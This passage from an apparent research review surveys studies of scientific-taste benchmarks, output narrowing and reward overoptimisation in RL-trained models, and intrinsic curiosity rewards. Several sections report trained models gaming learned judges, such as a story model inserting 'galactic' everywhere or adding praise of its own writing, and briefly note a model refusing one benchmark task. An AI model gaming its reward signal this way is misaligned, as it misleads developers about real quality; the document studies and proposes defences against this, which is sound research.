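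They then trained a small idea generator against each reward model. Another model rewrote each idea in plain language before scoring, so that persuasive wording wouldn't earn points. A general quality judge subtracted up to one point each for misrepresenting the literature, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance and incoherence.

The first researcher preferred the personalised generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did so in 17 of 30. Random choices would match or beat the combined total of 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. Beating GPT-4.1 also doesn't show that personalisation helped. The reward models provide a better test of that, because Gu and colleagues tried each one on the other researcher's ratings. On the first researcher's ratings, that researcher's own model ordered 76.6% of pairs correctly and the other researcher's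 model ordered 74.7% correctly. On the second researcher's ratings, the figures were 80.0% and 74.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to both researchers.

Gu and colleagues also ran the procedure with three language models in place of the researchers. Each model preferred the generator trained on its own ratings to those trained on the others' ratings, by margins from 19–11 to 29–1. For one of these models, the team also tested removing parts of the reward. The full system beat a version without the personal reward model in 51 of 76 comparisons, and a version without the general quality judge in 69 of 76, so the quality judge seems to have mattered more than the model of personal taste.

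Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas, but *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 15 comparisons from each researcher. The system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and then learns how much weight the researcher gives to each. Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than B on novelty and one point lower on generality. If a researcher weights both criteria at 0.5, A leads by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With weights of 0.2 for novelty and 0.8 for generality, the result is −0.4, and B wins. The system can also add conditional rules for preferences that fixed weights can't express.

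The system uses hindsight only while learning its scoring rules and a starting set of weights for everybody. A "student" model judges proposals using only what was known when someone could have written them. A "teacher" model then receives the research outcomes, identifies why the student's judgments were wrong, and revises the student's written instructions. For example, if the student gave a proposal a high novelty score merely because it claimed to be new, the teacher might require evidence for such claims. Each revision must improve results on held-out cases, and a filter rejects any that reveal the outcome.

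Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each made 15 comparisons for training and 10 for testing. The scoring gave more weight to confident choices and counted an answer as right only if it was right in both orders of the pair. The system scored 0.693 out of 1, and the best competing method scored 0.642. The shared starting weights and rules scored 0.680 before the system had learned anything about an individual, so personalisation added 0.013, equivalent to roughly one of the 70 test comparisons.

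Fan and colleagues also tried Scientific Judge as the shared starting point, and the personalised score fell to 0.644. This is slight evidence that citations predict researchers' preferences less well than a standard built with hindsight does. But a panel of language models supplied the "correct" verdicts for the hindsight training, based on their interpretation of later events.

### Designing experiments on a set problem

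In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test tactical taste by its results on eight tasks from AI development. In an example task they wrote but did not use, the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about five billion in nine languages. The model under test, or a human expert, describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding model runs it and reports back, so programming skill matters little. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

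The measure is compute efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared each model's average run with the best human attempt on each task, which is a demanding standard. Of the 20 models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It beat this baseline with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight.

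The experts kept some advantages. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also come with a clear score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

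They also had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known techniques or modified one, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so we can conclude little from this about how models compare with people. It may only mean that 40 hours of work on a well-defined problem seldom requires inventing a new component.

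### Anticipating what a field does next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) give models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and ask for research proposals. They compare more than 90,000 proposals with the papers the same communities published from January to August 2026. One measure compares reference lists. The other compares ideas part by part, including the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gives more weight to parts that rarely match.

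Human papers seldom match each other closely, so Zhong and colleagues use the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human level. The models averaged about 26% of that level on references and 18% on ideas. They matched problems and motivations far more often than approaches. For example, one 2026 paper addresses the delay when a large model has to fetch parts of itself from slower memory. Its method retrains the model to reuse parts it has recently fetched. One proposal for the same problem leaves the model unchanged and predicts which parts it will need next. That proposal counts as a miss on approach, although it may be sensible.

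Zhong and colleagues conclude that model proposals with no counterpart among human papers are weaker directions rather than opportunities the field has overlooked. They had eleven reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, compared with 54 for those with one.

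That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The two groups of proposals had almost the same overall rating, 38 and 39. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, so they were hardly blind. The human ideas came from finished papers, whose authors could already have dropped whatever failed. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers, so matching human ideas is clearly different from having good ideas.

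### Why the two benchmarks disagree

TasteVal supplies the problem and rewards any method that raises the score. IdeaTaste leaves much more open but rewards proposals for resembling what the field did next, so an original method that works gets no credit for its approach unless someone published something similar. On TasteVal, a model also learns from each experiment before designing the next, while on IdeaTaste it writes its proposal without running anything. A model could easily excel at TasteVal and do poorly on IdeaTaste, as many good experimenters are poor at forecasting their field.

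The models differ too, since Zhong and colleagues tested mostly cheaper or openly available ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and did not test Opus 5.5. A stronger model might do better, though Llama 4 Scout's result suggests that greater general ability doesn't always lead to a closer match.

Neither benchmark shows that a model wants to do novel work, because both assign the work and offer no alternative. Models come closest to a free choice in the IdeaTaste condition that gives them only a general area and lets them pick their own topics. In research on automating science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals as there were human papers. The papers covered 200 kinds of task, and the proposals covered 36. When the researchers assigned topics, the number rose to 125. When the model chose its own topics, it repeatedly picked the same few subjects, which is the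 opposite of what a drive toward novelty would produce. But each agent worked without seeing the others' proposals, so none could know that its subject was already crowded.

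## What optimisation does to a learned judge of quality

A learned judge can rank stories fairly well and still be a poor reward signal. Over hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning, a slight bias in the judge can become a fixed habit in the model being trained. The stories may become less varied, though each can still be good (narrowing), or they may get worse (overoptimisation). The two often occur together but have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

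### How a liking for the familiar narrows a model

Developers usually train a model to maximise the judge's average score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, treated here as the base model. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty itself is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P_trained / P_base) over the trained model's responses. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. For that to hold, r − β ln(P_trained / P_base) must be the same for every response, where r is the judge's score. Rearranging gives

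P_trained ∝ P_base × exp(r / β)

An extra point from the judge multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.25, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation for the judge's score. If several endings get the same score, the trained model uses them in the same proportions as the base model did.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work out what happens when the judge also has a slight liking for familiar text. They model its score as true quality plus α ln P_base, where α measures the strength of the liking. The formula then becomes

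P_trained ∝ P_base^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

Suppose the base model picks three equally good endings 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α is twice β. The power is then 3, so the probabilities are cubed to give 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The third ending drops from one story in ten to about one in 250, although no reader thought it worse than the others.

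A judge with a different bias can narrow a model's output in a different direction. If the judge gives the rarest ending one extra point and β is 0.25, that ending goes from 10% of stories to about 86%. Any consistent preference, not just one for the familiar, will narrow the output if β is small enough.

Fairly good evidence suggests that human ratings lean toward the familiar. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of assistants' answers from a public dataset, each pair containing two answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These figures can't go straight into the formula, because they refer to average predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Equally correct answers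 can also differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more predictable and better, in which case some of the apparent bias is good judgment.

Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because it comes from the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward model can retain the bias.

### Where the variety goes

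Zhang and colleagues also had a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model continue poems at different stages of its training. They measured diversity by converting each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracting the average similarity between embeddings from 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, compared with 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences.

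About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model had seen any preference data, so raters' preference for the familiar can't fully explain it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that training on examples can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the data.

Much of the variety also survives in the trained model. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five responses at a time, each with its probability, diversity stayed at around 30% after preference training. Human raters rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems. However, jokes already scored 2.93 when the model was asked for five at once without probabilities, so the probabilities added little there.

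The sameness is easy to see in the stories. When the researchers asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," the model wrote three times that a woman called Elara had vanished and that her side of the bed was cold. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) takes its title from a similar habit of making the hero a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

Different models also give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

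Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated texts are too easy a comparison. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original figures suggest.

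Counting ideas directly avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses used a river. However, time was among the least varied of their twelve topics, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows how often people today would make that comparison if given the same request. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that AI wrote most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues also leave open how much of the similarity between models comes from post-training, and shared pretraining text could produce some of it.

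*Artificial Hivemind* provides more direct evidence about judges. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models and other judges. Agreement was weaker among responses that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is statistical, since there is little difference in quality for a judge to detect. But the judge still gives these responses different scores, and training on those scores makes the higher-scoring responses more probable.

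### Predictable writers and their taste

If post-training makes a model write more predictably, it might also teach the model to prefer predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Training made the models' stories more predictable but hardly changed how they judged stories. Measured with a base model from the other family, surprise per token was 7% to 9% lower in stories from the trained versions of OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower in those from Zephyr. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. However, with only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase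 of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

When asked which text was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. These are small models, and a stronger judge might make this mistake less often. Still, the study shows that a model's narrow range of output is weak evidence that its taste is narrow.

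Narrowing is also easy for developers to miss. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on Gwern Branwen's website, observes that post-training often makes the default response look much better, while the loss of variety is visible only across many responses.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurement of overoptimisation at OpenAI. Human ratings at every point in training would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for human readers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller judges learned from most of those labels. The researchers then trained language models against the smaller judges and checked the results with the large one. Its score, which counted as true quality, first rose and then fell, following the curve

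R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the judge. Quality falls back to its starting level when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, if the curve still holds that far out. Larger judges had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Training judges on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned very little.

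Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because training pushes the model toward answers unlike any the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, the judge will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the judge would not normally cause this decline. Some answers would score high by luck, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise.

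The same problem can occur without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train a model directly on ranked pairs. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### What exploited judges rewarded

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model against LitBench's story judge, which learned from Reddit votes. The judge's score rose throughout the 200 training steps. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, the model's score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

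LitBench's data doesn't favour longer stories, but training exploited a different bias, which may have come from science fiction doing well in the votes. A galactic empire does no harm in one story, but a judge that scores stories one at a time cannot penalise its repetition across a thousand. Overoptimisation and narrowing therefore had the same source in this case. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in image generators, where training pulls every picture toward the single style that the judge scores highest.

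Jia and colleagues found that a model trained with a score-only judge added explanations and praise of its own writing, which made up about 22% of its average response. The figure was 10% for a model trained on examples alone and below 5% for the one trained with their rubric judge.

The damage from optimisation is easy to see in pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against HPS, a judge built from human preferences. The pictures became vivid and then unnaturally saturated. Under every judge they tried, some pictures also had structural faults, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

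The judges were poor at detecting such faults. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which one had visible flaws and the other had none. HPS scored the flawless picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. A judge called Aesthetic Score did so in only 84, and the best existing judge did so in 133. A judge trained mostly on well-formed pictures may never have needed to learn to check for the wrong number of limbs.

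The training method can make matters worse by magnifying trivial differences in score. A common procedure generates a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and often divides the result by the group's standard deviation. After that division, scores of 0.310, 0.311 and 0.312 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, as would scores of 1, 5 and 9. The model therefore learns as much from a meaningless gap between nearly equal responses as from a real one. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a run in which the score from a version of HPS kept rising while the pictures became heavily over-saturated at around step 160, and attributes this to the amplification. Its remedy is to have the judge compare pictures in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

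### Holding the model back

The penalty for moving away from the base model limits both kinds of failure. In the example of the three endings, doubling β lowers the power from 3 to 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. But the larger β also halves the weight of real differences in quality, so the model learns less of what the judge gets right.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It only made the model settle sooner, and true quality at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses the penalty still needs an outside measure of quality to know where to stop.

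Using several judges helps somewhat. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a judge that checks whether the requested objects appear, but the pictures still had unnatural colours and broken shapes. A detector for visible flaws was more useful, and it was built from only about 200 example pictures. On one benchmark, training with HPS alone raised the generator's realism from 0.36 to 0.45, and adding the detector raised it to 0.58. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, perhaps because some of the earlier gain came from garish colour.

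Baldo and colleagues add new penalties as training proceeds. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent stories and the judge's scores for them, and may write a rule against a habit that the judge seems to reward. A smaller model checks every new story against the rules, and each violation lowers the story's score by half a point. With this system, the model's score on the outside benchmark peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with a fall from 58.9 to 54.8 without it. The method depends on the large language model recognising bad habits once they have spread, which is easier than predicting them.

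### Refreshing the judge

Another approach is to keep updating the judge on the model's latest work. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, and the judge is updated at the start of each, true quality rises by an extra b × d × ln k. Each added stage therefore brings a smaller gain than the one before. The estimate assumes that each new judge is as good as the last.

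Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this with short stories of about 1,000 words. Qwen3-8B wrote the stories, and another copy of the same model judged them. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert, critiquing each story and scoring it out of 100. Training the writer directly on the expert's scores raised its average by 39 points. This gain was the target for more efficient methods, and the table shows how much of it each one recovered.

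| Judge used in training | Share of the gain recovered | Expert gradings, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Judge with a rewritten grading rubric | Up to 35% | About a fiftieth |
| Judge retrained on critiques, lighter versions | About 80% | As little as a twentieth |
| Judge retrained on critiques, fullest version | 100% | About a third |

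With the fixed judge, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred steps. Rewriting the rubric helped the first time and very little after that. Retraining worked much better, but only when the judge learned from the expert's written critiques. A judge trained on the same amount of data but without the critiques failed within 200 steps of every update.

That may explain why Baldo and colleagues had less success with retraining. They retrained their reward model on the habits their system had learned, and it could still be exploited. The reward model outputs only a score, like the judge that kept failing for Ye and Benton. But the two studies used different writers and different sources of feedback, so the comparison is only suggestive.

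Ye and Benton's percentages measure agreement with Claude, not with human readers. If Claude has its own leanings, a writer that recovers 100% of the gain has learned those too. They also ran each method only once or twice and used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fixed judge might have stayed useful for longer in a more cautious setup.

### Whether a fixed taste holds

A fixed judge ranks ordinary stories equally well throughout the writer's training, but the writer stops producing ordinary stories. In these experiments, a fixed judge was reliable for a limited amount of training and then misleading, and often nothing in its scores showed the change.

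A fixed judge can withstand considerable optimisation if its training included the kind of work that optimisation produces. Ye and Benton also restarted training from the original writer with judges saved from different rounds of the experiment, this time leaving each judge fixed. The judge trained only on the original writer's stories could not bring the new writer to the target, but judges from the second and third rounds, which had also been trained on stories produced under optimisation, could.

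Better judgment of single stories does not prevent narrowing, though. Even when Ye and Benton trained on the expert's own scores, which left no gap between judge and standard to exploit, the stories eventually became too alike, and the researchers had to stop the runs early.

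## Rewards for curiosity that a system computes for itself

A fixed judge of stories becomes unreliable as the writer changes. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes a reward that changes along with the learner, which would avoid this problem. Whenever the learner finds a shorter way to describe everything it has seen so far, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits it saves. The reward therefore depends on the learner's own progress rather than on readers' ratings.

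### Paying for saved bits

The length of a description depends on how well the learner can predict what it describes. With an efficient code, a symbol to which the learner gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A symbol it was certain of costs nothing, and the result of a fair coin toss costs one bit. The reward is

reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Both models must describe the same record. The count should also include the bits needed to describe the model itself. Otherwise a learner could memorise the record and appear to have compressed it to nothing.

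Suppose a learner studies three streams of 1,000 zeros and ones. The first is all zeros. The learner can already describe it in a few bits and can't shorten that description, so the reward is 0. The second comes from coin tosses. Describing it takes 1,000 bits both before and after study, so the reward is again 0. The third looks just as random at first, but a hidden rule predicts 86% of its symbols. Once the learner finds the rule, the symbols take about 584 bits. If the rule takes another 16, the total is about 600 bits, down from 1,000, and the reward is about 400. Studying the third stream again brings no more reward unless it contains another pattern.

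A separate part of the system, the controller, decides what to look at next, and reinforcement learning trains it on these rewards. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of a room where each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box produces random noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. This habit is close to a drive toward novelty because it doesn't depend on any particular pattern.

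### Beauty and interest

Schmidhuber builds a theory of aesthetics on the same quantity. Among things that an observer considers comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face and describe a new one by how it differs, so a face close to the typical one takes few bits and should look beautiful. Interest is the rate at which the description gets shorter, hence the remark in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) that "known beauty is boring". The third stream becomes more beautiful as its description shrinks from 1,000 bits to 600, but it is interesting only during the shrinking.

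This fits some familiar experiences with music. A song someone has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds arbitrary. The best choice is somewhere in between and depends on the listener. Schmidhuber observes that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schönberg more than people who have not.

As a theory of beauty, though, it has problems. A blank canvas takes fewer bits to describe than any painting. Schmidhuber can exclude the canvas because it isn't comparable to a painting, but then the theory relies heavily on the observer's sense of what is comparable, which it doesn't explain. Many readers also return to poems they know by heart. Schmidhuber sets aside pleasure that comes from memories, such as a song's link to a first kiss, and he could also suggest that the reader is still discovering patterns. Given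 both replies, it is hard to think of a poem that would count against the theory.

Schmidhuber's account of interest is easier to test. He suggests asking people to predict sequences with hidden patterns and to report how rewarding they find it. The reward should be greatest when their predictions are improving fastest and disappear once the predictions are perfect. The main human evidence he cites is a 2005 study in which a related measure predicted some patterns of visual attention better than earlier methods. This supports a link with attention, but not necessarily with reward, since people also look at many things they don't enjoy.

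*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) presents a more damaging objection, credited to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Someone who has stored a million such digits and then finds the seed can replace them all with the seed and the program. Schmidhuber's theory would reward this enormous saving, but most people would find it very dull. The objection holds for observers with limited computing time, which are the ones the theory is about. An observer with unlimited computing time could try every possible seed, so learning the right one would save it little or nothing.

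Looks proposes giving more weight to progress on data that matters to people, such as faces and personal relationships. This seems sensible, but the number of bits saved then no longer fully explains what people find interesting, because something else has to supply the weights.

### Counts, surprise and information gain

Measuring compression progress takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to retest its old and new models on its whole history. Many systems use simpler rewards.

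The simplest such reward is a bonus for rare observations. A common formula is 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times the agent has already made that observation. The first sighting gets a bonus of 1, the fourth gets 0.5 and the hundredth gets 0.1. This works reasonably well when the agent can see everything several times. In a larger world, almost every observation is the first of its kind. Any two 500-word stories, for example, differ somewhere, so the agent needs a rule for when to count them as the same. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that the measure then depends entirely on that rule.

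Another simple reward is prediction error, or surprise, often measured as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the agent assigned to what it then observed. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, used prediction error on the assumption that a learner will improve wherever its errors are large. This assumption fails for noise. An agent rewarded for surprise receives 1,000 bits for every 1,000 coin tosses, however long it has watched, but only 584 for the stream whose rule it has learned. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after an imagined agent that watches television static forever.

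Information gain avoids paying for static by measuring how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If the agent gave each possible world w the probability p₀(w) before the observation and p₁(w) after it, the reward is

Σ p₁(w) × log₂(p₁(w) / p₀(w))

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. If eight worlds were equally likely and an observation rules out six, the agent gains 2 bits. A coin toss that is unrelated to which world is real gains nothing. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that average surprise equals information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world worked. The difficulty with information gain is practical. The agent needs an explicit set of possible worlds and must update its belief in each, which is rarely feasible. For an activity as open as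 writing fiction, it isn't even clear what the possible worlds would be.

### Choosing the random display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) turns the noisy television into an exact test. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches off a display. Play leaves the display on, and each button press makes it show random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that produces them, so it learns nothing from them. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

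Inspection is more informative. An agent that inspects can generate the display's random output for itself, so it misses no information. If it skips inspection, it can't work out the missing answer by waiting, because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence.

Viteri and colleagues prove that, if the agent adds up its rare-observation bonuses over any fixed period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total skips inspection. In a rough calculation for 100 steps, an agent that inspects gets a total of about 20 at most, because afterwards it sees almost nothing but "no alarm" and "display off", which the machine reports with the same label. With the display on, half of the agent's observations can be other, less common labels, and the total is about 30. Better training would not help, because the proof is about agents that maximise the reward perfectly.

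A reward for surprise leads to the same choice under discounting, the usual practice of counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions can affect what it observes, also leads to that choice. Button presses change the digits on the display, so the agent keeps the display on, even though it learns nothing from controlling the digits.

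Information gain leads to inspection if the agent counts rewards over a fixed period or discounts later ones. A related reward based on squared changes in belief, called Brier gain, does too. If the agent adds up all rewards over an endless future without discounting, every policy earns 2 bits in total because the agent eventually becomes almost certain anyway, so it has no incentive to inspect. This exception requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that both rewards always favour a policy that gathers strictly more information if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every world some probability.

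Some rewards based on changes in belief still fail because they can favour an option that reveals less. Suppose four unknown bits make sixteen worlds equally likely. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward that adds up the absolute changes in each world's probability is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, 1 for each bit.

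Compression progress has a narrower failure. In another example, one button reveals a fact about the world and the other reveals the result of a coin toss, and every later observation repeats the first answer. Both records have the same simple structure, so a compressor that doesn't know which button is informative can save as many bits on either. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in one of the two possible wirings, a policy that never learns the fact can earn the maximum reward. They leave open what happens if the compressor knows which button is informative.

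### A test with unlearnable puzzles

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) describes a model that practised on 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and eight kinds that were pure noise. A scheduler chose what the model practised next and learned from one of several rewards. The compression reward measured improvement on a fixed set of test examples that the learner couldn't choose or change. The table shows averages over twenty runs.

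| How the scheduler chose | Practice spent on noise | Accuracy on test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | 21.9% | 38.7% |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 33.8% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network, a substitute for novelty | 25.1% | 37.1% |
| Prediction error on features related to actions | 17.9% | 34.7% |
| At random | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Learnable puzzles only | 0% | 39.1% |

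Rewarding prediction error drew the model to noise, as expected. Rewarding compression progress gave the best accuracy of the rewards, but only about one percentage point more than random choice. Even a scheduler that knew which puzzles were noise gained just 1.5 points over random choice, so this experiment left little room for a good reward to help. The reward that led to the least practice on noise gave lower accuracy than random choice, so the learner has to choose well among the puzzles it can learn as well as avoid noise.

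### When there is nothing left to learn

If a learner is rewarded for reducing its error on a fixed test, its total reward is the starting error minus the final error, whatever happens in between. A learner whose error falls from 10 to 7 and then to 6 receives 3 and then 1, for a total of 4. Since the error can't fall below some minimum, the total reward has an upper limit, and a learner that has mastered the subject has already received almost all of it. Noise can also produce a little reward at first, while the learner is discovering that each outcome is equally likely, but then the reward stops.

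This limit holds only if the learner loses reward when it gets worse. Otherwise, it can forget something, relearn it and earn the same reward again. When Mittal and Gupta tried ignoring losses, the reward added up to 1.42 while the model's test performance became slightly worse. Measuring progress on whatever material the learner is studying is also risky. In one test, progress measured that way was about 30, compared with about 0.7 on the fixed test. Schmidhuber's full method tests both models on the entire history, which should reduce this problem, but he says practical systems have looked at only parts of it.

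Learning-based curiosity therefore fades within any one subject, which is part of its purpose, because the learner then moves on to something else. A model trained this way might write stories as council minutes until it could predict them well, and then turn to another form. It would not develop a lasting preference for council minutes, though it might develop a lasting tendency to move on. The reward would support that tendency only while the model could still find things that were both unfamiliar and learnable. Schmidhuber's theory sets no overall limit on curiosity, because the learner's history keeps growing and may always contain new patterns.

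The reward also measures what is new to the learner, which may differ from what is new to readers. A model that had never seen a sonnet could earn a large reward by learning the form, but after reading thousands it would earn very little from another one, even if a reader found it fresh.

A curious learner also has to decide when to give up on a subject. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that the measures discussed so far come too late for this, because they register progress only after the learner has done the work. Using mathematical models of how data might arise, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. If the chance halved with every month without progress, it would be one sixty-fourth of its original value after six months. Experiments with three simple kinds of computer program showed the same trend.

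This rule is sensible for a learner with many subjects to choose from. But simple programs are very different from art or science, and some research problems produce no results for years before someone solves them. A learner that followed the rule strictly would abandon most of these problems.

Once developers finish training a model and freeze its parameters, it no longer receives these rewards. Any remaining drive is a habit left over from training, like the controller's habit of opening red boxes.

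### Curiosity within a context window

A language model with frozen parameters can still learn in a limited way. If its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, contains some examples of a new pattern, the model often predicts further examples better. Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether this in-context learning can provide a curiosity reward. They used a frozen model to predict the results of experiments and trained a second model to choose the experiments. Their new reward for an observation is the sum, over all later observations, of

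log p(later result, with this observation in the context) − log p(later result, with this observation hidden)

An observation scores well if hiding it would make later results harder to predict. The researchers prove, however, that no reward based on a finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every environment. One reason is that successive observations can be related even when there is nothing left to learn about how the world works. For example, rain at noon helps predict rain a minute later, even for someone who understands the weather perfectly, so observing it earns the new reward without teaching that person anything about how weather works.

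The problem disappears if each result depends only on the chosen experiment and some fixed unknown facts, not on earlier results. With an ideal predictor, the average reward then approaches information gain as the series of experiments gets longer. Writing a story doesn't meet these conditions, because each sentence depends on the ones before it.

Elmoznino and colleagues tried the method on three tasks with independent experiments: estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and working out how potions change stones in a game called Alchemy. In the noisy version of each task, a model trained to seek surprise did worse than one that chose at random. On the measurement task, it learned to prefer the noisiest places. Training on the new reward worked about as well there as training directly on the measure of success. In Mastermind without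 noise, surprise did about as well as the other rewards, which helps explain why it remains popular.

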